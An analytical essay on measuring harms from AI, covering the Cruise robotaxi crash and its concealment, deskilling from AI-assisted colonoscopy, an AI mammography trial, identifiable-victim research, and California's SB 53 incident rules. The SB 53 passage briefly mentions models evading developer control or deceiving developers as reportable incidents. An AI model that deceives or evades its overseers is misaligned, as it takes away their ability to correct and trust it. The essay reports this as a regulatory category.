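On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. News reports generally didn't name her, but she counts as an identified victim. Three weeks later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Cruise stopped all driverless operations within days, and General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business the following year.

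Teoh and colleagues name this crash and Herzberg's death as two that were enough to damage public confidence and shut down programmes. Adkins, quoted by Smart Cities Dive, warns against "overreactions caused by a single viral video". But the DMV had reasons to act besides the crash itself, so its action doesn't by itself show that one victim outweighed millions of uneventful miles.

What Cruise had told regulators mattered most. The DMV accused the company of misrepresenting safety information as well as running unsafe cars. It said that, the day after the crash, Cruise showed officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, before it dragged the pedestrian. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the full video but had connection problems, and that they hadn't pointed out the dragging. In 2024 Cruise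 admitted filing a false report about the crash to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. A regulator that relies on companies to report their own crashes has good reason to punish concealment, however many people the cars have hurt.

Cruise's earlier record was also poor. In August 2023, the DMV asked it to halve its fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire engine. Teoh and colleagues count 41 driverless Cruise crashes that were possibly worth reporting to the police. They couldn't calculate a rate because Cruise published too little about its mileage. If Cruise had driven the roughly 5 million driverless miles it claimed by that autumn, the rate would be about eight crashes per million miles, twice the average human rate in the IIHS study and three times the rate in San Francisco that year. If that is roughly right, suspending Cruise probably prevented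 more crashes than it caused, at least in the short run.

The dragging was evidence about Cruise's whole fleet, because every car ran the same software that had failed to recognise that a person was under the car. One human driver's terrible mistake is little evidence about other drivers, but a software fault can raise the estimated risk of a thousand cars at once. So even a regulator that gave identified victims no extra weight could have had grounds to act after one case.

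Regulators' treatment of Waymo in 2026 offers a rough comparison. In January one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told federal regulators the same day, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026). The agency opened an investigation, and Waymo kept operating. In November the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", after its cars repeatedly drove into construction zones. Waymo said the incidents near the construction site on Highway 101 involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), but it stopped freeway driving in every market (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

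A regulator can thus let a company keep operating after a child is hurt and restrict it when nobody has been hurt. The woman in San Francisco still affected the outcome, because without her there would have been no dragging to conceal and probably no suspension that month. It is impossible to tell from one case how much of the response came from sympathy for her and how much from the concealment and the software fault. Experiments can separate these influences by describing the same harm with and without an identified victim.

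## AI in cancer screening: harm through lost skill, benefit through earlier detection

A growth that a doctor overlooks today could take ten years to become a fatal cancer. To avoid waiting that long, researchers can measure a surrogate outcome, which for bowel cancer is usually the adenoma detection rate. This is the share of a doctor's colonoscopies (examinations of the bowel with a camera) in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Doctors remove the adenomas they find, so a missed one may become a cancer they could have prevented.

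The number of future deaths then follows from a short calculation:

extra deaths = people examined × usual risk of dying from a later cancer × proportional increase in that risk

Researchers estimate the last term by combining the change in the detection rate with earlier studies of how detection rates relate to later cancers. This works only if changing the surrogate (the detection rate) also changes the outcome (later cancers). For example, tobacco-stained fingers predict lung cancer because many smokers have them, but washing off the stains doesn't lower the risk.

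### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. As part of a trial, they used it on some dates and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and in the three months after.

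The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI's help become less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

The study had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible for the result. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been more hurried, although the suspension must have freed some of their time. The team had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

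The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find, because their median age was 59, compared with 62 before, and adenomas become more common with age. But more of them were men, who tend to have more adenomas, and adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result. The team couldn't fully adjust for why patients had come, because the reason was unknown for 37% of them.

Another possible explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. This could explain why the detection rate fell furthest at the centre where it had been highest, from 39.7% to 27.6%, and only from 21.7% to 20.9% at the centre where it had been lowest. It doesn't easily explain the overall drop, because rates at the weaker centres should have risen, and they fell at all four centres.

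The examinations with AI are harder to interpret. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, more than the 22.4% they found without AI in the same months but less than the 28.4% they found before they began using AI. The AI may have helped a little if the later patients had fewer adenomas, but if the doctors had lost skill, it made up only about half of the loss. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats the study as an early signal, which seems about right.

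### Did the skill loss replicate?

The closest thing to a replication is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. They used this as a surrogate for the adenoma detection rate, which is itself a surrogate for patient outcomes.

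| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group got significantly worse. The experienced doctors dropped 1.1 points, but the 95% interval, calculated from the counts alone, runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 3, so a loss nearly as big as the Polish one is still possible. These doctors also gained nothing from the AI and may never have relied on it.

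The timing also differed, since the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady after AI arrived, though doctors may have improved over those years for other reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a Polish study of six doctors, reports better independent work from those who had trained with AI. Lasting loss of skill therefore seems unlikely to be universal, but nobody has ruled it out by repeating the original Polish comparison under the same conditions.

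### From missed growths to cancers and deaths

If the whole 6-point drop was real and AI caused it, the next step is to estimate its effect on cancers and deaths. The standard source for this is *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death* (Corley, Jensen and colleagues, 2014), which linked the detection rates of 136 American specialists to 712 cancers that appeared between six months and ten years after a colonoscopy. Each extra percentage point of detection was associated with a 3% lower risk of such a cancer and a 5% lower risk of a fatal one. *Association of Physician Adenoma Detection Rates with Postcolonoscopy Colorectal Cancer* (Schottinger, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) found the same two percentages among 735,396 more recent patients.

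A 6-point drop multiplies the risk of a later cancer by 1/0.97⁶, or 1.20, and the risk of a fatal one by 1/0.95⁶, or 1.36. The number of extra cases also depends on how common these cancers are to begin with, which differs a lot between the two studies. The average risk was about 7.7 cancers per 10,000 people a year in the older study and 2.6 in the newer one, which was limited to people aged 50 to 75 whose colonoscopy had found no cancer.

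For every 100,000 colonoscopies that AI-accustomed doctors perform without AI, the extra cases over ten years would be:

| | Drop of 1.6 points | Drop of 6.0 points | Drop of 10.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers, using the newer risk | 13 | 52 | 97 |
| Cancers, using the older risk | 38 | 154 | 289 |
| Deaths, using the newer risk | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| Deaths, using the older risk | 14 | 57 | 113 |

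The range of 1 to 113 deaths accounts only for chance in the Polish result and the choice of baseline risk. Both American studies followed the typical patient for only about three years, so the ten-year totals assume a constant yearly risk. The newer study recorded 36 deaths, and longer follow-up would probably have raised its death rate. If the suspension of screening caused the drop, the number of deaths due to AI is zero.

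### Differences between doctors and changes within one

The American studies compared different doctors, while the Polish study looked at a change in the same doctors. Doctors who find few adenomas may also be worse at other things, and Corley and colleagues point out that they might leave more pieces of polyp behind when they remove them. Poor removal would then cause some of the extra cancers among their patients, but a good doctor who became less watchful without AI would not start removing polyps badly.

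The harm also depends on which growths the doctors miss. In the Polish study, doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to turn into cancer, after AI was introduced (0.063 per colonoscopy) as before (0.062). If they overlooked mainly small, slow-growing adenomas, the table overstates the harm, perhaps by a lot. But advanced adenomas were rare enough that the study could have missed a sizeable change. The detection rate also left out sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can become cancer too. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sessile Serrated Lesion Detection Rate and Colorectal Cancer Risk and Mortality*, found that patients whose doctors detected these lesions most often had a 31% lower risk of later cancer than patients whose doctors detected them least often.

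Two older Polish studies come closer to the right comparison because they followed doctors whose detection rates changed. In *Increased Rate of Adenoma Detection Associates With Reduced Risk of Colorectal Cancer* (2017), improvement was associated with a 37% lower risk of later cancer among patients and a 50% lower risk of death from it. Pilonis, Spychalski and colleagues (2025), in *Adenoma Detection Rates by Physicians and Subsequent Colorectal Cancer Risk*, studied 789 doctors and found a benefit only among those whose detection rates started below 26%. Those doctors' patients had 31.8 later cancers per 100,000 people a year if the doctor improved and 40.7 if not.

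If a fall in detection rate raises cancer risk as much as an equal rise lowers it, doctors with rates below 26% would cause about 89 extra cancers per 100,000 colonoscopies over ten years, and doctors who stayed above 26% would cause roughly none. The biggest drop at any of the four centres in Budzyń's study, from 39.7% to 27.6%, would then have been harmless. But this threshold is disputed. Corley and colleagues saw no sign of one, and in Dutch data reported in GI & Hepatology News' *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate*, patients of doctors outside the top fifth had two to three times the risk of a late cancer compared with patients of the top fifth.

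Even these studies don't isolate a change within one doctor. Both counted doctors who stayed in the top category as "improved", so their results still partly compare good doctors with mediocre ones. Doctors who raised their detection rates may also have become more careful in other ways, and losing the habit of looking closely would not necessarily undo all of those changes.

### The Swedish mammography trial

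The evidence on breast cancer screening is much stronger, because the MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. In the AI group, AI marked suspicious areas and sorted the mammograms by whether they needed one reader or two. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main result, the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and either before the next one or within two years. The group sizes below come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper.

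| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive types | 43 | 59 |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* overstates the evidence by presenting the 12% difference in interval cancers as a reduction due to AI. A real reduction is plausible but unproven, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to show that AI was not more than 20% worse, and it did.

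Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, are a better surrogate than detected ones, since a programme can always find more cancers by finding harmless ones. But better reading can't prevent an interval cancer if there was nothing yet to see at the last screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) reviewed 119 interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer on the earlier mammogram in only 31%. The rest may have grown since the screening or been invisible to a human reader.

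The AI group had about 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other 64 or so must be either cancers that the next screening would have caught or cancers that would never have harmed the woman. Finding the first kind early may save lives, but finding the second kind, known as overdiagnosis, leads to needless surgery and anxiety. According to the position paper, it is reassuring that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive, with no spread to the lymph nodes, but some small invasive cancers also grow too slowly to cause harm. Data from the next round of screening would help to distinguish early detection from overdiagnosis, because if AI merely found cancers earlier, fewer should appear in the AI group in that round.

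The trial didn't report deaths. Suppose that finding a would-be interval cancer at screening cuts the woman's risk of dying of it from 20% to 10% (both numbers are invented). By the trial's middle estimate, AI would prevent 21 interval cancers per 100,000 women screened, and so about two deaths. Across the trial's 95% interval, the effect would range from six deaths prevented to three caused per 100,000. The middle estimate implies about one death prevented among the 53,000 women in the AI group, far too few for the trial to detect. These figures omit any lives saved by catching other cancers a round earlier.

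### The total depends on where the AI is switched on

MASAI measured what happens when radiologists have AI, and the Polish study measured what happens when doctors used to AI don't. The same system could have both effects, and whether it does more good than harm would then depend on how often it is available:

average change in detection = share of examinations with AI × gain − share without AI × loss

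Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If the rate falls by 6 points when doctors who are used to AI work without it, AI must be used in at least 43% of colonoscopies to do more good than harm. A hospital that used it for every examination would get the full gain, but one that could afford it in only one room out of four would detect fewer adenomas than before it introduced AI.

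The break-even share could be higher. Budzyń's team suspects that the doctors in those trials performed worse than usual on the examinations without AI, which would make AI look better than it is. If the whole 6-point loss was present in the trials, the true gain over a world without AI is only 2.1 points, and AI has to be on 74% of the time to break even. In the Polish centres, detection with AI was lower than before AI arrived, so no share would be high enough. The inexperienced doctors in Norway gained with AI and didn't get worse afterwards, so for them any share would be enough.

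These break-even points treat every percentage point as equally valuable. Critics of AI colonoscopy say that most of the extra growths it finds are tiny and unlikely to become cancer. That may be right, but the Polish doctors didn't find fewer advanced adenomas, so the growths they missed might also have been mostly low-risk.

Mammography could have a similar problem. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers became worse at finding breast cancer when they expected AI support. If the same radiologists read both groups' mammograms in the MASAI trial, working with AI could have affected how they read without it, and the comparison would include any such effect. A doctor who uses AI at one hospital and works without it at another could also raise detection at the first and lower it at the second, and the first hospital's records would show only the gain.

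## Do named victims count for more, and should they?

In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished between an individual life and a statistical life. He wrote that if a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs an operation to keep her alive until Christmas, people will swamp the post office with small change to help her. But if a report warns that without a sales tax Massachusetts hospitals will decline and preventable deaths will rise slightly, hardly anyone will shed a tear or send money.

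Schelling's girl has a real counterpart in Jessica McClure, a toddler who spent 58 hours trapped in a Texas well in 1987. The public sent her family more than $700,000. But Jessica differed from a statistical child in many ways, so her case can't show which of those differences led people to give.

### What the early experiments found

Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, listed four of these differences. People know a lot about someone like Jessica. She is certain to die without help. She makes up the whole group in danger, so a rescue saves everyone in it. And the accident has already happened. They wrote pairs of scenarios that differed in only one of these ways and asked 127 people how important it was to act:

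| First version, or second version | Rated separately (86 people) | Compared directly (41 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Victim described, or anonymous | 8 to 13 | 4 to 1 |
| Deaths certain, or only probable | 26 to 6 | 11 to 8 |
| Everyone at risk saved, or a tiny share | 44 to 13 | 21 to 3 |
| Action after the exposure, or before it | 12 to 24 | 7 to 9 |

(Each cell gives the number of people who put the first version ahead, then the number who put the second ahead. Nearly all the others rated the two as equal.)

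The share of deaths prevented was the only difference that clearly mattered under both methods. In the pair testing this difference, a road safety programme would save 25 lives a year, either all 25 lost at one highway interchange or 25 of the 50,000 lost on American roads. Participants may have assumed that the interchange programme was better value or more likely to work, so they didn't necessarily value the lives differently.

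A second study, of 121 visitors to Pittsburgh's airport, again found no effect from describing a victim, even with a photograph. People gave a pedestrian bridge higher priority when the two deaths it would prevent were described as two of four at an intersection rather than two of 1,700 in the state, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Jenni and Loewenstein suggested that the identifiable victim effect might be due entirely to the share of people at risk who would be saved.

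If so, the choice of comparison group could change how people react to an estimate of deaths from AI. Pollution controls on the Southaven turbines would prevent about four deaths a year. That is 88% of the estimated deaths from the site, but only about 0.005% of the 83,000 deaths a year that Masley attributes to outdoor air pollution in the United States.

Loewenstein came to doubt that the share saved was the full explanation. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) tested whether identifying a victim affects giving even when people learn nothing about the victim. They gave students $10 each, and half then lost it by drawing a card. Students who kept their money could share it with a loser they knew only by a number. Those who drew the number before deciding how much to give gave $3.42 on average, and those who drew it afterwards gave $2.12. The researchers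 assigned students to the two versions in groups of ten, so the result is less certain than 76 separate choices would suggest.

Researchers gave 234 people in Pittsburgh $5 each and a letter asking for donations towards a house for a poor family. Some letters said that the charity had already chosen the family from a list, and others said that it would choose one. Neither version identified the family. People gave an average of $2.93 if the charity had chosen and $2.33 if it hadn't, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

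Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, examined whether people also give more when the identified victims are a group. They asked 247 Israeli students how much they would give towards a drug costing 1.5 million shekels, which would save either one sick child or eight. For one child, the average offer was 47 shekels without any identifying details and 84 with the child's age, name and photograph. For eight children, the details made almost no difference, with average offers of 44 shekels without them and 43 with them. When the children were not identified, people offered about as much to save one as to save eight.

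These averages are unstable, though. Stating only the single child's age lowered the average offer from 47 shekels to 26, for no obvious reason. Each version had only about 30 to 50 participants, so a few generous people could have moved its average a lot.

### Larger studies and failed replications

*Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with 2,003 Americans online. Identifying the victim had no detectable effect on how much people would give, whether there was one child or eight. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) repeated a donation experiment from *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007). It also found no effect, with an interval that allows identification to explain at most 0.3% of the variation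 in people's responses.

*The identifiable victim effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identification and helping. At that size, a random person who saw an identified victim would give more than one who didn't about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if identification had no effect. The effect seemed reliable mainly for a single victim, or in appeals for money that showed a photograph of a poor child who bore little blame.

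When Maier and colleagues reanalysed those results to correct for journals' tendency to publish positive findings, the correlation fell to 0.002. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* warns that their statistical method can pull the estimate of a real effect towards zero. That is a good reason not to take 0.002 literally, but it doesn't explain why two new experiments also found no effect.

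Naming a person can even make people less willing to help them. Wiss, Andersson and colleagues (2015), in *The influence of identifiability and singularity in moral decision making*, told 1,232 people that a measles vaccine would go to one child in Kenya unless they chose to vaccinate five other children instead. The researchers made real donations according to the answers. The share who kept the vaccine for the one child was:

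| Experiment | One child unnamed | One child named and pictured |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, first | 37% | 26% |
| Sweden, second | 22% | 21% |
| United States | 33% | 52% |

In Sweden, people were more likely to say that the child shouldn't get "special treatment" when they had seen his name and picture. Wiss and colleagues also cite a Swedish study of 1,270 adults on health care priorities, in which identification had a negative effect. The Swedes in the vaccine experiments were students, whereas the Americans were a broad sample of adults, so nationality may not be the reason they differed. Still, the effect among the Americans was large, with a name and photograph leading about one person in five to vaccinate one child instead of five.

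The share saved has a stronger effect, but it doesn't always appear. Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, ran ten studies with 9,187 people in total. In two of them, 84% and 77% chose a project that would treat six out of six patients over one that would treat six out of 100. When the high-share project would treat only four patients, support for it fell to 46% and 38%. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated two older experiments on the share saved. They confirmed one result twice but found the reverse of the other result three times.

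Erlandsson also found that people preferred saving fewer patients now to saving more a year later, but didn't prefer saving fewer identified patients to saving more unidentified ones. Timing could matter more than names in cancer screening, where a missed growth might take ten years to kill.

On this evidence, a name and a picture make little or no difference to the average donor, though they can make a considerable difference in some settings. If people care more about Bowen Wan, the engineer whose parents are suing OpenAI, than about 650 unnamed victims of air pollution, we shouldn't assume it is simply because she has a name. A real victim also has relatives who give interviews, and perhaps chat logs that reporters can quote, and a short questionnaire reproduces little of that.

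### Politicians and other officials

Most of these experiments asked students, shoppers or online volunteers to give a few dollars. Officials spend other people's money and may have to defend their choices. They also often compare several options at once, which seems to weaken the effect. In Jenni and Loewenstein's first study, people who rated scenarios separately gave certain deaths more weight than probable ones, but those who compared the two directly showed no clear preference. An agency that ranks ten safety programmes side by side may therefore be less affected than a minister who hears about one dead child.

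There is less research on officials, and it gives little reason to think they are immune. In preregistered survey experiments, elected officials in Chile consistently ignored statistics and relied more on information from personal experience when judging policies. Poliscidata's *Politicians Not Immune* summarises experiments in which Belgian, Canadian and Israeli politicians were at least as prone as ordinary citizens to several common decision-making errors. None of those errors concerned named victims, and the anecdotes in the Chilean experiments featured a person but also differed from the statistics in other ways.

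Doctors are a closer match because they decide about both individual patients and groups. Kogut and Ritov cite research by Redelmeier and Tversky in which doctors were more likely to order an extra test when considering one patient than when considering a group of similar patients. Ritov and Garcia (2022) conclude that knowing patients' names can lead people to allocate scarce medical resources less efficiently and save fewer lives. They recommend setting priorities beforehand and leaving the allocation to people who aren't treating the patients.

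It is still unknown whether AI regulators behave the same way. The suspension of Cruise can't settle the question, because the regulator had reasons to act that were unrelated to sympathy for the victim.

### The moral argument

If people do favour named victims, they might be right to. Daniels at first thought the preference had no moral force, but came to believe that reasonable people can disagree about it (*Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, 2012). *Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, 2015) collects work on the question from psychology, law, ethics and public health.

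The argument for equal weight has three premises:

1. Each death in an estimate is the death of a particular person.
2. A death is just as bad for that person if nobody can tell who they are.
3. Public policy should give equal weight to deaths that are equally bad.

The economist Kip Viscusi, whom Jenni and Loewenstein cite, makes the related point that every statistical victim eventually becomes an identified one. That is true of people who will die in next year's car crashes, but not of people who die from power plant pollution, because even their doctors can't tell which deaths it caused. Premise 2 still applies to these pollution victims. Premise 1 is less secure, because an estimate of 650 deaths could reflect a much larger number of people whose lives were each shortened slightly. The argument still works if we count years of life lost instead of deaths.

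The argument for giving priority to the named comes from contractualism, a family of moral theories. *Bounded Morality* (2026) summarises such theories as asking whether a choice can be justified to each affected individual, often by looking for the strongest reasonable objection. Applied to risk, the argument goes like this:

1. A policy must be justifiable to each person separately.
2. The strength of a person's objection depends on how much they stand to lose and how likely they are to lose it.
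3. Objections from different people can't be added together.

The philosopher Johann Frick has defended a view that gives priority to people whose risk is concentrated. On this view, a name matters only because named people often face concentrated risk.

Suppose a health service can either treat one patient who will die without treatment, or remove a one-in-a-thousand risk of death from each of a thousand other people. Either choice saves one life on average. If all deaths have equal weight, the two choices are equally good. The contractualist argument implies that the service should treat the patient, because the patient's objection to not being helped is a thousand times stronger than anyone else's.

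That seems a reasonable way to break a tie. But if a million people face the one-in-a-thousand risk, about 1,000 of them will die, and the argument still favours the one patient because no individual's objection has become any stronger. Very few people would accept a thousand deaths to prevent one. Data centre pollution adds a risk of only a few in a million for each person, so on this view hardly anybody could object to it, however many people it killed. Supporters of the argument can avoid this result by treating the strength of individual objections as one consideration among several, but they then have to decide how many extra deaths would outweigh a stronger objection.

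#### Risk and ignorance

The second premise of the contractualist argument also depends on what "likely" means. In one of Jenni and Loewenstein's scenarios, a company has sold poisoned yogurts to ten of its roughly 1,000 customers. As far as anybody knows, each customer has a 1% risk of dying. In fact, ten of them will certainly die unless someone finds them, which puts them in the same position as the patient in the hospital. If the facts determine the strength of an objection, the patient has no priority over any of those ten.

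A chatbot user with undiagnosed ketoacidosis is in a similar position. The user is already in danger but hasn't been identified. If not knowing who the user is weakened their claim, a company could weaken its users' claims by deleting its chat logs. Jenni and Loewenstein describe a related problem in politics, where advocates would have an incentive to draw attention to the identifiable people their own policy would save.

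#### Consent and fairness

There are other reasons to treat a concentrated risk differently. People often accept small risks in return for something they want, but hardly anybody would accept certain death. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) points out that paying the sum regulators use to value a statistical life doesn't entitle anyone to kill a person. It also lists questions about who benefits from a risk and who chose to run it. A person who asks a chatbot about a rash has chosen to use it and may benefit from the answer. People living near the Southaven turbines may have had no choice and no benefit, and spreading the risk among them doesn't change that.

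Fairness also matters when somebody decides who will bear a harm. *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes* (2021) describes a harm that must fall on one of 100 people. Simply picking one of them, Bob, seems unfair. A lottery would be fairer to him, though it would make all 100 worry. That fairness is a reason to spread the risks a policy creates, but it has little bearing on whether to rescue a patient whom no policy singled out.

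#### People named only afterwards

None of these arguments supports giving extra weight to people we can identify only after the harm. When a city decides whether to allow driverless cars, nobody knows whom they will kill. If the cars reduce everybody's risk, no resident has reason to object at that point, including those who later die in a crash. Some residents would have reason to object if the cars lowered the risk for passengers but raised it for others, such as pedestrians.

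Giving named and unnamed victims equal weight therefore seems the better rule for counting harm from AI. Priority for concentrated risk is most plausible in a rescue, when one person is known to be in danger and the alternative would also save about one life.

### When adding up harms is not enough

Giving every death equal weight doesn't settle how to add up harms. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, start with a single person:

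harm = max(0, min(d, u′) − u)

Here u is the value of what happened to the person, u′ is the value of what another choice would have led to, and d is a default, the value the person could reasonably expect. If full health is worth 1 and death 0, a user who dies after bad advice but would otherwise have recovered fully suffers a harm of 1. If the best available treatment would have left the user at 0.5, the harm is 0.5.

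The number of people harmed depends on the alternatives considered and on what counts as a cause. Beckers and colleagues discuss a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, so 20% die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have the same death rate, but doctors prefer Treatment 1. Compared with no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody and Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of those it kills would have died anyway. Beckers and colleagues reject this baseline because a doctor who treated nobody would then harm nobody. They count as harmed everyone Treatment 2 kills, and everyone who dies under Treatment 1 but would have survived under Treatment 2. By this count, Treatment 2 harms 20% of patients, and Treatment 1 harms 16% if the two treatments' effects are independent. The 20% for Treatment 2 resembles a count of etiologic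 deaths, while the 10% resembles a count of excess deaths.

The obvious way to measure harm to society is to add up the harm to individuals. Beckers and colleagues object that this leaves out who they are. Suppose a policy harms 1,000 people out of 100,000 by one unit each. The total is 1,000 whether the victims are a random selection or all belong to the same poor minority, but most people would judge the two policies very differently. They propose a correction:

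total harm = sum of individual harms + α, if any protected group is harmed disproportionately

A group counts as disproportionately harmed if its average harm exceeds the population's average by a chosen margin, β. Suppose all 1,000 victims live in one neighbourhood of 5,000 people. The average harm is 0.2 there and 0.01 in the whole population. If β is 0.1 and α is 500, the total rises from 1,000 to 1,500. If the victims were spread evenly across the population, the neighbourhood's average would be 0.01 and the total would stay at 1,000.

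A protected group can be as small as one person, so the formula also applies to the patient and the people with small risks. If one death counts as a harm of 1, letting the patient die is a harm of 1 + α, and leaving the others at risk is a harm of N, the number of them expected to die. The formula favours the patient only if N is less than 1 + α, so α is the number of extra statistical deaths that society would accept to save one person from certain death. With α at zero, every death has equal weight, and with an enormous α, the patient always comes first. The formula doesn't determine the right value, so whoever uses it has to choose one openly.

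The margin β can make the correction miss diffuse harm. Most of the 116,000 people in the area affected by the Southaven turbines are Black, which is the kind of pattern the correction is meant to catch. But even if all 4.4 estimated deaths a year occurred among these 116,000 people, their average risk would rise by only 38 in a million a year, far too little to exceed a margin of one in a thousand. For risks this small, it would make more sense to use the ratio of the group's added risk to everyone else's.

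Beckers and colleagues also consider replacing each probability with the weight people seem to give it. They use this to explain a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross, in which five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of death. If the risk comes from poisonous gas, people judge it worse than one certain death. If it comes from driving to buy headache pills, they judge it not as bad as five million headaches. The expected number of deaths is five in both cases, but people exaggerate the unfamiliar risk and treat the familiar one as zero.

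The same idea could explain why buyers might want a driverless car that travels at the speed limit, even if they knew a slower one would have half as many fatal accidents. But how people respond to small risks is a poor guide to how many of them will die. Giving small risks a weight of zero would leave the data centre deaths out of the count, along with any lives that an AI system saves through equally small reductions in risk.

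## What AI laws and incident registers count

Suppose an update to a chatbot used by 50 million people across a continent makes it slightly worse at recognising medical emergencies. About 400,000 of these users would have died within the year anyway. The update adds 500 deaths, one for every 100,000 users, and nobody can tell which deaths they are. If a user dies that year, the chance that the update was responsible is about 1 in 800. A careful study shows all this, and the company accepts it. Whether the company has to tell a regulator depends on how each law defines an incident.

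*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found reporting rules specific to AI only in the European Union, California and New York as of May 2026.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to companies that train the largest AI models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an online archive, gives the definition of a "catastrophic risk". It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

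- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The 500 deaths are ten times the threshold, but poor medical advice isn't on the list. The deaths may not count as a single incident either. The company could argue that they came from many separate conversations, and a regulator could reply that they all came from one update. An earlier draft would have helped the regulator because it covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. A year of bad advice from the same model looks a lot like a course of conduct. The 500 deaths would also have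 passed that draft's threshold of 100 people, but it still required a "dangerous capability".

SB 53's monetary threshold counts only damage to property, so the deaths cannot be converted into money to reach it. If preventing one death is worth about $10 million, the value Muller used for data centre pollution, 500 deaths come to $5 billion, but none of that counts towards the threshold.

Companies must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Whether an incident qualifies depends mainly on what the model did, and for some incidents the number of victims hardly matters. One injury is enough if a company loses control of its model, and a model that deceives its developer can trigger a report even if no one is hurt, as long as the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. That makes sense for a law about biological attacks,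 hacking and loss of control, but it leaves out deaths from ordinary use, however many there are.

The company might still have to publish a transparency report for the update, because SB 53 requires one for every new or "substantially modified" model. The report has to cover the model's intended uses and, for the biggest companies, their assessments of catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to estimate deaths from everyday use.

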